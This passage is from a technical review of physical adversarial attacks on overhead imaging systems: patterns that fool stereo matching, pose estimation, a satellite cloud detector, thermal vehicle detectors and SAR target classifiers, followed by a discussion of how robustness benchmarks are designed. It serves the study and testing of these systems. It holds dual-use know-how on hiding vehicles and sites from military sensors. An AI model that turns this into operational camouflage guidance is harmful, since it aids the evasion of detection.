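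A pattern can also cover a whole object. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) applied one to a 1:30 scale model car. In the distances computed from 300 pairs of phone photographs, the car tended to merge with its background.

### A disc that hides the camera's position

The methods above assume that the camera positions are known, but some networks have to estimate them from the images. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) disrupts these estimates with a disc made of 12 identical wedges. The disc looks the same after a turn of 30°, so cameras at different points around it record nearly the same background, and the network estimates nearly the same position for each.

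The researchers printed discs with a radius of 15 or 20 cm, put one of 24 objects in the middle, and photographed it with five cameras 20 to 50 cm away. They designed the discs using a network called DUSt3R and tested them on five others. An accuracy of 1 means the estimated directions and relative positions are all correct.

| Network | Ordinary desk texture | Kaleidoscope of desk texture | Optimised kaleidoscope |
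|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| MASt3R | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Ray Diffusion | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Ray Regression | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| PoseDiffusion | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| RelPose++ | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

In the middle column, which serves as a control, arranging an ordinary texture in a kaleidoscope caused 59% to 80% of the total loss, so most of the effect came from the symmetry and the rest from optimisation. Ordinary repetition again had little effect. In a digital test, woven fabric and two kinds of tile gave accuracies of 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the desk, while kaleidoscopes cut from the same three textures gave 0.32 to 0.45.

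### What carries over to satellites

The ambiguity between matches comes from geometry, so it applies at any distance. Satellite and street-level systems also share some software. Masquil and colleagues' satellite program can run MonSter, which the PatchHunter attack fooled. Liu and colleagues show distorted output from SGM, the classical method behind many satellite height maps, but they give no error rates for it, and they attacked a version of MonSter trained on street scenes.

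The kaleidoscope is the least likely to work from orbit. A satellite measures its own position and orientation, and its camera model describes where each image was taken from. The software corrects only a small remaining error, so a symmetrical disc cannot make it treat two distant viewpoints as the same.

Making an object vanish into the distance would also be harder in satellite images than with side-by-side cameras, where a shift of zero means infinite distance. In Masquil and colleagues' program, every real point has a shift of at least 50 pixels. At a GSD of 0.3 m and a base-to-height ratio of 0.5, a shift of zero would put the pattern 30 m below the lowest point in the tile. An analyst would probably notice a pit that deep in flat ground, and a modest terrain check would remove it.

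PatchHunter's test patches had holes and stood upright, with the road visible through the holes several metres behind. Holes in a sheet lying on the ground would show ground at the same height as the sheet, so they would not break the smoothness assumption. A perforated canopy or net above the ground would be closer to the original test.

Here too, the pattern would have to be large. PatchHunter's printed blocks were 10 cm wide, a third of a pixel at a GSD of 0.3 m. At 10 pixels per block, each would have to be 3 m wide, and a grid of 8 by 12 blocks would cover 24 by 36 m. But the two images can be seconds apart, so the pattern does not have to keep working through a change of season or weather between them.

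### Could a pattern disturb co-registration?

Co-registration also depends on matched points, but it combines points from the whole image. If the software averages 1,000 matches to find the offset between two images, and 20 of them lie on a pattern and are wrong by 3 m, the result moves by only 6 cm. Many programs also discard outliers, or drop a point if its second-best match is nearly as good as its best, which removes most points on a repeated pattern.

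The risk is greater where the pattern is almost the only detail in view, such as on snow, sand or water. Knowing the satellite's orbit would not necessarily help, because a 3 m error is smaller than the 5 m location accuracy Maxar states for WorldView Legion. A shift of the whole image could then produce false changes along every sharp edge.

Published attacks on image alignment edit the image files. In *Towards Robust Image Stitching*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) add faint noise that disrupts matching between overlapping photographs. *PoInit-of-View* (2026) corrupts matches between views so that the errors spread to the estimated camera positions and then to the 3D model. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) uses a similar attack on a network that estimates camera positions and depth together.

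*PatchPoison* (Wadekar, Bachina and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a visible pattern. It inserted a checkerboard of 12 by 12 pixels into the same corner of every photograph of an object. The software matched the checkerboards to one another, although they corresponded to no fixed point in the scene, and this badly distorted its estimates of the camera positions. A real checkerboard on the ground would stay in one place, so it would be a good landmark and could even improve the alignment, unless the software mismatched its squares.

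## Patterns seen by multispectral and radar sensors

A sheet that matches the surrounding soil in an ordinary photograph can stand out in the near infrared, and radar may hardly detect it. Researchers have designed surfaces to mislead each of these sensors, but they have run most of the tests on computers. The main exception is a printed board that one team filmed from drones with visible and thermal cameras.

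### Why a matching colour is not enough

A multispectral sensor records brightness in several wavelength bands, some of them outside visible light. If a surface has reflectance ρ(λ) at wavelength λ, its value in band k is roughly

$$r_k = \int \rho(\lambda)\, w_k(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

where w_k is the sensor's relative sensitivity at each wavelength in that band. Matching a visible colour fixes three of these averages, for red, green and blue. It puts no condition on ρ at longer wavelengths, so two surfaces of the same green can differ widely in the near infrared.

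Leaves absorb most red light and reflect much of the near infrared. Suppose a field of crops reflects 5% in red and 45% in the near infrared, while a green paint reflects 5% and 15%. A common vegetation index divides the difference between the two values by their sum, which gives 0.8 for the crops and 0.5 for the paint. The paint could look like crops in a colour image and still be easy to tell apart from them on a map of the index.

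Sentinel-2 records 13 bands, and an attacker can't choose the 13 values freely because choosing a material means accepting its reflectance in every band. Czaja and colleagues suggested in 2018 that designers could keep adversarial patterns physically possible by using databases of measured spectra and models of how materials mix.

### Designing with eighty paints

Andrew Du, who led the field test of printed car patches, and other researchers took this approach in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*. They bought 80 exterior paints, measured the spectrum of each and averaged it over Sentinel-2's bands. The result is a table C with 13 rows and 80 columns. Every pixel p of their pattern had to be a mixture of these paints:

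$$p = Cw, \qquad w_q \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{q=1}^{80} w_q = 1$$

The weight w_q is the share of paint q. Painting the colours side by side averages their reflectances in this way if the painted areas are much smaller than a pixel, which would be easy with 20 m pixels. Stirring the paints together does not produce the same average. The researchers write that no pixel needs more than 13 paints, although the theorem they cite gives a limit of 14 for 13 bands. They also adapted the non-printability score to favour mixtures close to a single paint.

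### Making clear ground read as cloud

The attack targeted a copy of CloudScout, a small neural network designed for the European satellite PhiSat-1. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023) calls CloudScout arguably the first neural network to detect cloud on board a satellite. The network labels each image cloudy or not cloudy, and the satellite sends only the images labeled not cloudy to the ground. A pattern that makes the network label a clear image cloudy could therefore keep that image from reaching an analyst.

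The researchers trained their copy on 513 Sentinel-2 images, which they cut into 2,052 pieces about 10 km wide. In the last stage of training, a piece counted as cloudy if cloud covered more than 70% of it. The detector uses only two blue bands and one near-infrared band, and it was right on 95% of test images.

The pattern was 100 pixels, or 2 km, on each side. The researchers pasted it into 2,000 clear images at random positions and angles, with random noise and changes in brightness, and adjusted the paint mixtures to minimise

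$$-\sum_k \log f(x_k) + \alpha\,\Phi + \beta\,\Omega$$

Here f(x_k) is the detector's confidence that image k is cloudy, and Φ is the adapted non-printability score. Ω measures how much the pattern differs from a chosen landscape in the red, green and blue bands, so lowering it camouflages the pattern. The table gives results on 400 other images that the detector had correctly classified as clear.

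| Restrictions on the pattern | Images called cloudy | Average cloud confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0% | 0.05 |
| Any reflectance values | 97% | 0.95 |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 88% | 0.83 |
| Mixtures close to single paints | 81% | 0.75 |
| Close to single paints, camouflaged as hills | 72% | 0.70 |
| Close to single paints, camouflaged as desert | 63% | 0.61 |

The pattern covered less than 4% of each image, yet the detector often assigned a label that should require 70% cloud. Restricting the design to real paints lowered the success rate by only 9 percentage points. Camouflaging the design that succeeded 81% of the time as hills lowered the rate by another 9 points, and camouflaging it as desert lowered it by 18, probably in part because one blue band affects both the detector and the visible colour.

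The experiment had no control using a plain white square of the same size. White paint can pass simple brightness tests for cloud, so a large bright area alone may have caused some of the effect.

Splitting the pattern into smaller squares made the attack much less effective, so an attacker could not simply divide it among scattered plots of land. Four squares with half the side length cover the same total area, but they fooled the detector on only 13% of images when spread out and 38% when close together. Adding two more squares raised the rate to 28% for the spread-out arrangement and left it almost unchanged for the close one.

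Nobody built the pattern or photographed it from orbit. The researchers say they could not coordinate a test with a satellite, and that painting 4 km² was beyond an academic budget. At the $10 per square metre assumed earlier for printed sheets, that area would cost about $40 million. They note that some solar farms and airports are larger than this. The simulation represented the atmosphere only through random changes, but haze brightens blue light most, which would affect two of the detector's three bands.

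### More bands as a defence

The researchers then trained three larger detectors and designed a new pattern against each. Widening the network's layers reduced the attack's success from 81% to 62%, adding two layers reduced it to 75%, and using all 13 bands reduced it to 4%. The larger detectors were slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

A paint that resembles cloud in three of Sentinel-2's 13 bands will usually look different from cloud in some of the other ten. Imitating cloud is especially hard in the 1,375 nm band, because water vapour low in the atmosphere absorbs nearly all the light at that wavelength. High cloud therefore looks bright, while the ground looks dark whatever its colour.

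The 4% figure may still overstate the benefit. The researchers multiplied each paint's reflectance by the spectrum of sunlight, but calibration had already removed that spectrum from the Sentinel-2 images. Unless they corrected for this elsewhere, the simulated paints would have been too dark at the longest wavelengths, where sunlight is weak. Unlike the original detector, the 13-band version uses bands at those wavelengths.

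Extra bands give less protection against someone who edits the image file, because an editor can change each band separately and is not limited by how a real paint reflects in all of them. Xu and colleagues consider the threat more serious for hyperspectral images, which have many narrow bands, because the data have so many dimensions and labelled examples are scarce. One digital attack they describe reduced a classifier's accuracy to 35%.

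*Anti-Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection* (2026) considers how to protect a ground site from a hyperspectral sensor on a passing aircraft. Anomaly detectors flag spectra that differ from their surroundings, so they need no examples of the target. The goal is a single perturbation that interferes with most detectors, because the site's owner won't know which one the aircraft uses. The paper assumes that the owner can estimate the sensor's wavelength range from existing systems.

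### Patterns in thermal images

Near-infrared sensors record reflected sunlight, but thermal-infrared sensors mainly record heat that the surface itself gives off. The power emitted per square metre is

$$j = \varepsilon\sigma T^4$$

where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant and ε is the emissivity, a property of the surface between 0 and 1. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes patterns designed for visible light as ineffective against thermal sensors for this reason.

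In sunlight, however, colour does affect temperature. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, use the relation

$$T = \left(\frac{aG}{\varepsilon\sigma} + T_{\text{air}}^4\right)^{1/4}$$

where G is the strength of the sunlight and a is the share the surface absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. With sunlight of 800 W/m², an emissivity of 0.9 and air at 20°C, this gives 110°C for black and 47°C for white. Real surfaces stay cooler because the formula leaves out the heat that moving air carries away, but the black one is still hotter.

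Long and colleagues photographed printed colour charts with visible and thermal cameras and trained a small network to predict the thermal brightness of each colour. This let them optimise one set of colours against both visible and thermal detectors. They printed the designs on foam boards 1.2 m square, put the boards on car roofs and filmed the cars from drones. The cars went undetected in both kinds of image at distances from about 10 m to 90 or 100 m.

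Plain boards in five single colours, a useful control, hid vehicles in 3% to 6% of cases in visible images and 5% to 11% in thermal ones, compared with 71.5% and 75.6% for the optimised design. The paper presents this as a real-world comparison, but 71.5% is also one of its digital results, and it doesn't state how many flights or frames were tested. The flights are therefore good evidence that the method can work outdoors, but weak evidence of how often it does.

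The effect should fade after sunset, when G is zero and the formula gives every colour the same temperature. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by building patterns from materials with different emissivities. Their program arranges about 20 industrial materials, including aluminium (emissivity 0.15) and ceramic (0.90), in a dartboard layout. In simulation, the patterns succeeded in 64% to 82% of cases on one collection of drone images, compared with 2% to 11% for random patches. In simulated snow, desert and night scenes, the patterns succeeded in 54% to 59% of cases.

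Huang and colleagues argue that the contrast between materials survives changes in air temperature, but their model leaves out reflected heat. An opaque surface reflects a share 1 − ε of the thermal radiation from its surroundings. For two materials at the same temperature T under a sky with an effective temperature T_sky, the difference in brightness is

$$(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)\,\sigma\,(T^4 - T_{\text{sky}}^4)$$

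The contrast is strong under a cold, clear sky but nearly disappears when low cloud is about as warm as the ground. Nobody has built these patterns to test how much this matters.

Both designs would be too small to resolve in a typical thermal satellite image. Each thermal pixel from Landsat 9, a US mapping satellite, covers a square of ground about 100 m on a side, so a 1.2 m board would fill less than 0.02% of it.

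### What a radar image records

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and combines the echoes collected along its flight path into an image. It works at night and through cloud. A surface looks bright if it sends much of the pulse back to the antenna. How much it sends back depends on its shape, roughness and electrical properties. Calm water reflects the pulse away like a mirror, so it looks dark. Rough ground scatters some of the pulse back, and wet soil reflects more than dry soil.

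By a common rule, a surface counts as smooth to radar if its bumps are lower than λ/(8 cos θ), where λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the incoming pulse and the vertical. At 9.6 GHz, a typical radar frequency, the wavelength is 3.1 cm and the limit at 45° is about 5 mm. A coat of paint a tenth of a millimetre thick hardly changes the roughness, and ordinary paint does not conduct electricity, so a printed pattern with strong visible contrast would almost disappear in a radar image.

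Metal corners have the opposite effect. In a trihedral reflector, three metal plates meet at right angles, and a pulse that bounces off all three returns towards the radar. With square plates of side a, the largest echo corresponds to a radar cross-section of

$$\frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

A corner reflector made of three square 30 cm plates has a peak radar cross-section of about 310 m² at 9.6 GHz, the same as a metal sphere about 20 m across. Doubling the side length of the plates makes the echo 16 times stronger.

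### Reflectors against target recognition

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) presented attacks designed as simulated radar echoes from small structures. The method could place these structures in a vehicle's radar shadow, where hardly any of the pulse arrives and a real reflector would have little effect. In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023), Ye, Kannan and colleagues therefore required every structure to be on the vehicle. They tested one to three simulated structures against nine classifiers, using 100 images of military vehicles, and achieved much higher success rates than the earlier method. But before scoring the earlier method's designs, they removed any structures that were off the vehicle, a restriction the method had not been designed for.

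Ye and colleagues also assumed a fixed viewing direction. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, removed that assumption. Each of their reflectors works over about 90° of compass direction, so four facing different ways cover the full circle. The program chooses their positions and orientations, Θ, to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J\big(I_n + R_n(\Theta),\, \ell\big)$$

I_n is the radar image of the vehicle from direction n, R_n is the simulated echo of the reflectors from that direction, and J is the classifier's loss for the true label ℓ. This is the same idea as EOT, with radar directions as the transformations.

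The images came from MSTAR, a public collection from the 1990s that shows ten kinds of military vehicle and other targets from many directions. Lemeire and colleagues simulated reflectors with 30 cm plates and attacked AConvNet, a classifier that correctly identified 99.6% of ordinary test images. The fooling rate is the share of those correctly identified images that AConvNet mislabelled once the reflectors were added.

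| Reflectors | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | 82.2% |
| One, radar direction known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One, radar direction known exactly | 99.2% |

The random reflectors also covered all compass directions, so the difference between 7.4% and 69.1% is good evidence that the design matters. By contrast, the printed vehicle decals of Shrestha and colleagues did little better than their controls against detectors. The 99.2% figure is much weaker evidence, because the researchers scored each design on the same image they had used to create it. They note that earlier studies tested only this easier case.

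Four reflectors designed against AConvNet also fooled another network, AlexNet, in 76.9% of cases, but other combinations transferred less well. Xu and colleagues report that digital attacks on radar images tend to transfer better than attacks on optical images. Lemeire and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows whether this is also true of physical attacks.

All of these results come from simulations, and Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system. Their model ignores pulses that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector, and it lets the radar receive echoes from reflectors that the vehicle would block. It also assumes that the attacker knows the radar's specifications and can position every reflector precisely. Reflectors in the chosen positions could obstruct moving parts of the vehicle, and any on the ground would be in the wrong place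 once it drove away. The simulated radar was on an aircraft about 5 km away.

Another proposal, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), targets software that finds objects in a larger radar scene. It reports missed detections and false alarms, but describes physical use only as a possibility.

### One installation for several sensors

An attacker could combine visible and radar patterns with little interference, because ordinary paint is nearly transparent to radar. Metal reflectors would produce the radar pattern, and paint on them would produce the visible one. Adding a thermal pattern is harder because the top layer affects both colour and emissivity. Most ordinary paints have an emissivity of about 0.9 whatever their colour, so a coat of paint would cancel the low emissivity of bare aluminium. Huang and colleagues' design would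 need a coating that is dark in visible light but emits little heat.

Producing the same error in every sensor is also difficult. A few reflectors can make radar software misidentify a vehicle, but they add to the radar echo and would not make a metal vehicle disappear. If a roof pattern hid the vehicle from an optical detector, radar would probably still detect an object there.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) describes this problem at sea. A printable patch on the hull of an uncrewed boat made one camera detector fail to detect the boat in 6 of 33 images and another in 8 of 35, but it never made either detector label the boat as a harmless vessel. Each missed detection would leave a radar track with no matching camera detection, which a simple check could flag.

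The attacker's task also depends on how the software combines its inputs. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical--SAR Object Detection* (2026) distinguishes between systems that merge features from the two images early and systems that combine separate decisions at the end. If a system raises an alert whenever any sensor detects a vehicle, the attack must fool every sensor at once. Three independent attacks that each succeed 70% of the time would all succeed only 34% of the time. In a system that merges features early, a strong enough disturbance in one image might spoil the joint result.

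*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study on self-driving cars in which Li and colleagues tried to fool a camera, a laser scanner and a radar at once with a single object. A car's sensors observe the object at nearly the same moment and from nearly the same place. Optical and radar satellites usually pass at different times and look from different directions, so one installation would have to work under both sets of conditions.

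No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a single ground installation against optical, thermal and radar sensors from above. Long and colleagues' foam board comes closest, having been tested against two sensors at drone height. A full-size dummy vehicle with a metal body and a heater would probably be a more practical way to mislead all three. It would not depend on a weakness in any particular machine-learning model, and it would resemble the Chinese proposal, reported by Defense One, to disguise one vehicle as another.

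## How robustness is tested

An attack can succeed 96% of the time in one test and 70% in a slightly more realistic one. Tests also differ in what they count as success and in whether they include a control, so published success rates are seldom comparable.

### Six levels of realism

| Level | What is real | What success can establish | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded pixel changes | The original image | Someone who can edit the file can cause the error | Everything that happens before the file exists |
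| Inserted patches | The scene around the patch | A pattern confined to one area can cause the error | Printing, lighting, blur and the shape of the surface |
| Rendered 3D scenes | Usually only the background photograph | The pattern works from many angles and in many kinds of light | Real materials and sensors |
| Scale models | A printed pattern and a camera | The pattern survives printing and photography | Full-size materials and the atmosphere |
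| Drone flights | A full-size pattern outdoors | The pattern works at that height and pixel size | Most of the atmosphere, and the satellite's optics and processing |
| Satellite images | Everything | The pattern works on the passes in the test | Other sites, sensors and seasons |

A bounded pixel change may alter every pixel, but only up to a fixed limit, such as 8/255 of the brightness range. It is the easiest change to test and the least like a marking on the ground.

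Rendered scenes allow an exact comparison between ordinary and camouflaged cars. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery*, a version of the camouflage study mentioned earlier, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) rendered each scene once with each kind of car, keeping the background, light, camera and car positions the same. They designed the textures with a simple renderer that supplies gradients, then tested them in Blender, a graphics program that simulates light more accurately. The table gives the success rate averaged over three detectors.

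| Texture | Simple renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Designed, any colours | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Random, any colours | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| Designed, five fixed colours | 37.2% | 56.0% |
| Random, five fixed colours | 3.3% | 19.0% |

In the more realistic Blender test, the unrestricted design's advantage over random colours fell from 95 points to 54. The Blender scenes also used different background photographs, so the renderer may not account for the whole change. The five-colour design did better in Blender, so a simpler test does not always give an upper limit on success.

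Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in public aerial images. This partly physical test includes distortions from the printer and camera, but not the light and shadow at the airfield. They also photographed patches with model aircraft from several angles and distances, but gave example results instead of success rates.

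Some attacks tested with drone flights greatly reduced scores, but the RAND team's attempt in the desert failed. The table's last row still appears to have no published example.

### Why random corruption is a weak test

Take a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights w_i, and let each value change by up to ε. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by

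$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

An attacker who knows the weights can choose every sign so that all the changes push the same way. The score then moves by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

If the weights are all the same size, the designed change is √n times as large, where n is the number of values. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, so the ratio is almost 390. Real networks are not this simple, but the calculation shows why thousands of random trials can miss a change that a design program finds in a few steps. The ratio is much smaller for small patterns. A car-roof sheet that supplies only 33 values at a GSD of 0.3 m would have a ratio below 6, which may be one reason small patterns sometimes do little better than controls.

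Corruption tests also use an average where a security test needs a worst case. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, measure the fall in accuracy as

$$\Delta = P[f(x)=y] - \mathbb{E}_{c}\,P[f(c(x))=y]$$

Here c is a corruption such as haze or blur, and f(x) = y means that the model gives the right answer. Resistance to a designed pattern r, from a set R of permitted patterns, calls for a different quantity:

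$$\Delta_{\text{worst}} = P[f(x)=y] - P[f(x\oplus r)=y \text{ for every } r \in R]$$

A model can have a small Δ and a Δ_worst close to its full accuracy. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark that is not specific to satellite images, one model scored 99.67% for robustness to random changes but had 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks.

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* gives the most direct comparison of random and adversarial fog in images from above. The researchers trained eight classifiers on each of two public collections of labelled scenes: UCM, which has 21 land-use types at a GSD of about 30 cm, and NWPU, from which they removed the cloud category. Their attack, FogFool, generates natural-looking random fog and mixes it with the image so that the fog supplies 60% of each pixel's value. Most of the classifiers kept more than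 90% of their normal accuracy at that density. FogFool then adjusts the fog in 20 small steps to mislead the classifier. At the same density, the adjusted fog succeeded on 96.8% of UCM images and 99.96% of NWPU images, excluding images the classifier already got wrong.

FogFool is closer to a bounded pixel attack on a foggy image than to a test of fog, although its output looks like weather. Its adjustments to the fog were small. Each step could change the fog by at most 1/255, and the adjustable part of the fog supplied 48% of the pixel's value. Apart from a little smoothing, the final image therefore differed from one with ordinary fog by at most about 10 brightness levels out of 255. Dense fog left only 40% of the scene's own contrast, so those 10 levels were as large relative to the scene as 24 would be in a clear image.

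### How the measures can disagree

Average precision (AP) depends on how a detector ranks its correct and false boxes by confidence, rather than on a single alarm threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over object types. The attack success rate usually depends on the threshold, because it counts the objects that the detector misses at that threshold. For a series of images, a tester can also record the longest run of consecutive misses.

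An invented example shows how these measures can give conflicting results. The same car appears in ten consecutive images. Without a pattern, it scores 0.9 in every image. The detector also draws a few false boxes that score 0.4, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. A dash means the detector draws no box around the car.

| Pattern | Car's score in images 1 to 10 | Fall in AP | Attack success rate | Longest run of misses |
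|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.9, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 | 0 points | 80% | 3 |
| B | –, –, –, –, –, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 50 points | 50% | 5 |
| C | –, –, 0.9, –, –, 0.9, –, –, 0.9, 0.9 | 60 points | 60% | 2 |

Pattern A has the highest success rate but does not change AP, because the car still ranks above every false box. Lowering the threshold to 0.42 would defeat this pattern completely. Pattern C causes the largest fall in AP, and pattern B hides the car longest.

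The best pattern also depends on how the operator combines the scores from different images. If an alert requires an average score above 0.5, with a missing box counted as zero, pattern A fails with an average of 0.54, while B and C succeed with 0.45 and 0.36. If one detection is enough for an alert, all three fail.

Studies define success rates differently. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues count the cars that the detector loses after the attack, then subtract any that it finds only after the attack. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 cars at first, then loses 60 but finds 5 that it had missed. The ordinary success rate is 60/90, or 67%, and theirs is 55/90, or 61%. Yu and colleagues' change-detection rates and Du and colleagues' objectness reductions instead measure how far scores fall.

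The measured effect of an attack also depends on the reference used for scoring. Lian and colleagues' 2022 benchmark treats the detector's output on clean images as 100% AP. This avoids crediting the attack with aircraft the detector had already missed, but it counts false detections in the clean images as real aircraft.

### The 2022 and 2023 benchmarks

In the 2022 benchmark, Lian and colleagues designed a patch using each of ten detectors, then tried every patch on all ten. They also used a patch of random noise as a control. The next table shows how much of the clean AP remained for five of the detectors when patches were placed on the aircraft.

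| Detector | Random noise | Patch designed on this detector | Strongest patch designed on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 75.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 29.6% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 79.0% |

Random noise alone accounted for 24 of the 75 points SSD lost, 11 of the 26 points Swin Transformer lost, and only 6 of the 94 points YOLOv2 lost. Without this control, a reader would attribute these losses entirely to the design.

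The table also shows that an attack with full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) does not always find the worst pattern. Seven patches designed on other detectors reduced YOLOv5n's performance more than the patch designed on YOLOv5n itself. The design program had probably stopped at a poor solution, so when a white-box attack does little damage, the cause may be a poor search rather than a robust model.

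Lian and colleagues did not run a control with random-noise patches beside the aircraft, reasoning that patches there covered none of the target. That was a mistake, because in Du and colleagues' digital tests, even random strips beside a car lowered the detector's score for the car.

Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, extended this work to 23 classifiers and 20 detectors. They tested seven kinds of noise and weather at five strengths, five pixel attacks on classifiers, and four patch attacks on detectors. They ran the patch attacks on edited images and with 1:400 model aircraft.

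The models ranked differently against designed attacks than against natural disturbances. YOLOv5 ranked first under six of the seven disturbances and YOLOv3 under the seventh, but neither was among the top five detectors against patches designed to be placed beside the aircraft or against the patterned ground described earlier. Among the classifiers, a small Swin Transformer ranked first in simulated fog, rain and snow but was outside the top five under PGD, an attack that takes many small steps. A model chosen for its performance in bad weather could therefore be poor at resisting adversarial patterns.

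Every classifier's accuracy fell below 0.05% under AutoAttack. This shows that none of the models is safe against someone who can edit the image file, but the test is too severe to rank them. Testing at several attack strengths would be more informative.

### Unseen places, unfamiliar models and adapted attacks

A fixed pattern needs to be tested on places and dates that its designer did not use, because the design may depend on a particular shadow or roof edge that will not recur. Splitting the images at random into design and test sets is not enough if neighbouring tiles show the same street, since one tile can end up in each set. Splitting by location avoids this overlap.

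Transfer tests are necessary because attackers often do not know which model the operator uses. In one experiment, FogFool used three classifiers to design its fog, and the researchers then tested the fog on five others. Its average success rate was 83.7% on NWPU and 51.6% on UCM. One average can hide large differences between models. On UCM, FogFool narrowly beat the best rival method, which averaged 50.6%, but its lead came entirely from AlexNet, a 2012 network. Without AlexNet, FogFool averaged 53% and the rival 58%.

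A defence also needs a test against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose D is a step that cleans the image before the model f reads it. The attack should then search for

$$\max_{r \in R}\; J\big(f(D(x \oplus r)),\, y\big)$$

where J is the loss for the correct label y. Many tests instead design the pattern without D and add D afterwards. The FogFool researchers did this with JPEG compression, and PGD's success rate on one classifier, ResNet50, fell from 100% to 21.6%. The result shows that compression disrupts a pattern whose designer ignored it. An attacker who included compression in the design loop might do much better.

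Some defences also make the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the weakness, a problem called gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes how the measured robustness of many models fell sharply under AutoAttack's more demanding tests. It also stresses that scores depend heavily on the attack's settings. A good test therefore includes many steps, several random starting points and at least one attack that does not use gradients.

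### Tests of earth-observation foundation models

REOBench tests foundation models (large general-purpose models like Prithvi) on six tasks, ranging from labelling scenes to answering questions about an image. It applies 12 kinds of corruption to the images, each at five strengths. These include cloud, haze, blur, missing strips of data, rotation and changes of scale.

The following results are for scene classification.

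| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under corruption | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVSA | 84.6% | 55.3% | 29.4 points |
| SatMAE++ | 91.4% | 67.5% | 23.9 points |
| GeoRSCLIP, large | 97.4% | 91.8% | 5.6 points |
| VHM | 80.6% | 76.7% | 3.9 points |

RVSA and SatMAE++ learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, while GeoRSCLIP and VHM also learned from text. Li and colleagues suggest that training on text favours general features that survive small disturbances. Averaging hides some severe failures. Motion blur alone cut SatMAE++'s score from 91.4% to 29.4%.

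The size of the fall in accuracy is not enough to judge a model. VHM had the smallest fall in this task, but GeoRSCLIP was 15 points more accurate on corrupted images. In the question-answering test, the model LHRS-Bot fell by only 0.16 points. It scored 35.72% on clean images and the same under seven of the nine corruptions used for that task. This suggests that its answers hardly depended on the image, in which case it would be useless despite being robust.

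Larger models were not consistently more robust. The larger versions of GeoRSCLIP and RemoteCLIP lost less accuracy than the smaller ones in scene classification but more in object detection and in labelling individual pixels. REOBench covers only high-resolution optical images, which excludes Sentinel-2 and radar data. It also omits change detection and adversarial attacks.

Some work examines other kinds of natural variation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) assesses how well geospatial models' confidence matches their accuracy and how sensitive the models are to data unlike their training data. *Now We Know?* (2026), which compares the models TerraMind and THOR, cites EarthShift, a benchmark of real-world shifts in the data. These tests help an operator who moves a model to a new region, but they do not search for a worst case.

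### DARN as a case

Yadav and Sawai (2025) included a designed attack in their robustness test of DARN. DARN is a decoder, the part of a system that turns a foundation model's features into a map. It estimates how difficult each image is and adjusts its dropout rate, the share of internal values it randomly switches off, between 10% and 50%. For the test, Yadav and Sawai attached DARN to TerraMind, kept TerraMind's parameters fixed, and compared DARN with a standard decoder.

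Tests of the DARN decoder used the validation images from six mapping tasks in GeoBench, a public benchmark. The tasks cover cattle, solar panels, tree crowns, land cover, cashew plantations and crop types. Under 15 standard corruptions, DARN reduced the average corruption error by 17%, from 0.72 to 0.60. Under a single-step attack that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, DARN's robustness score was 7.5 points higher than the standard decoder's.

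The corruption result is fairly informative, but the attack result is weak evidence of security. Yadav and Sawai give no absolute scores for the attack, so the gain could be from 5% to 12.5% or from 60% to 67.5%. They acknowledge that they trained each decoder only once, so a difference of a few points could partly reflect chance.

A single-step attack is also a weak test of robustness, as it was for the change-detection models. In the FogFool experiments on UCM, a single-step attack succeeded in 65% of cases on average, while PGD succeeded in 99.8%. Against ResNet50, the success rates were 44% and 100%.

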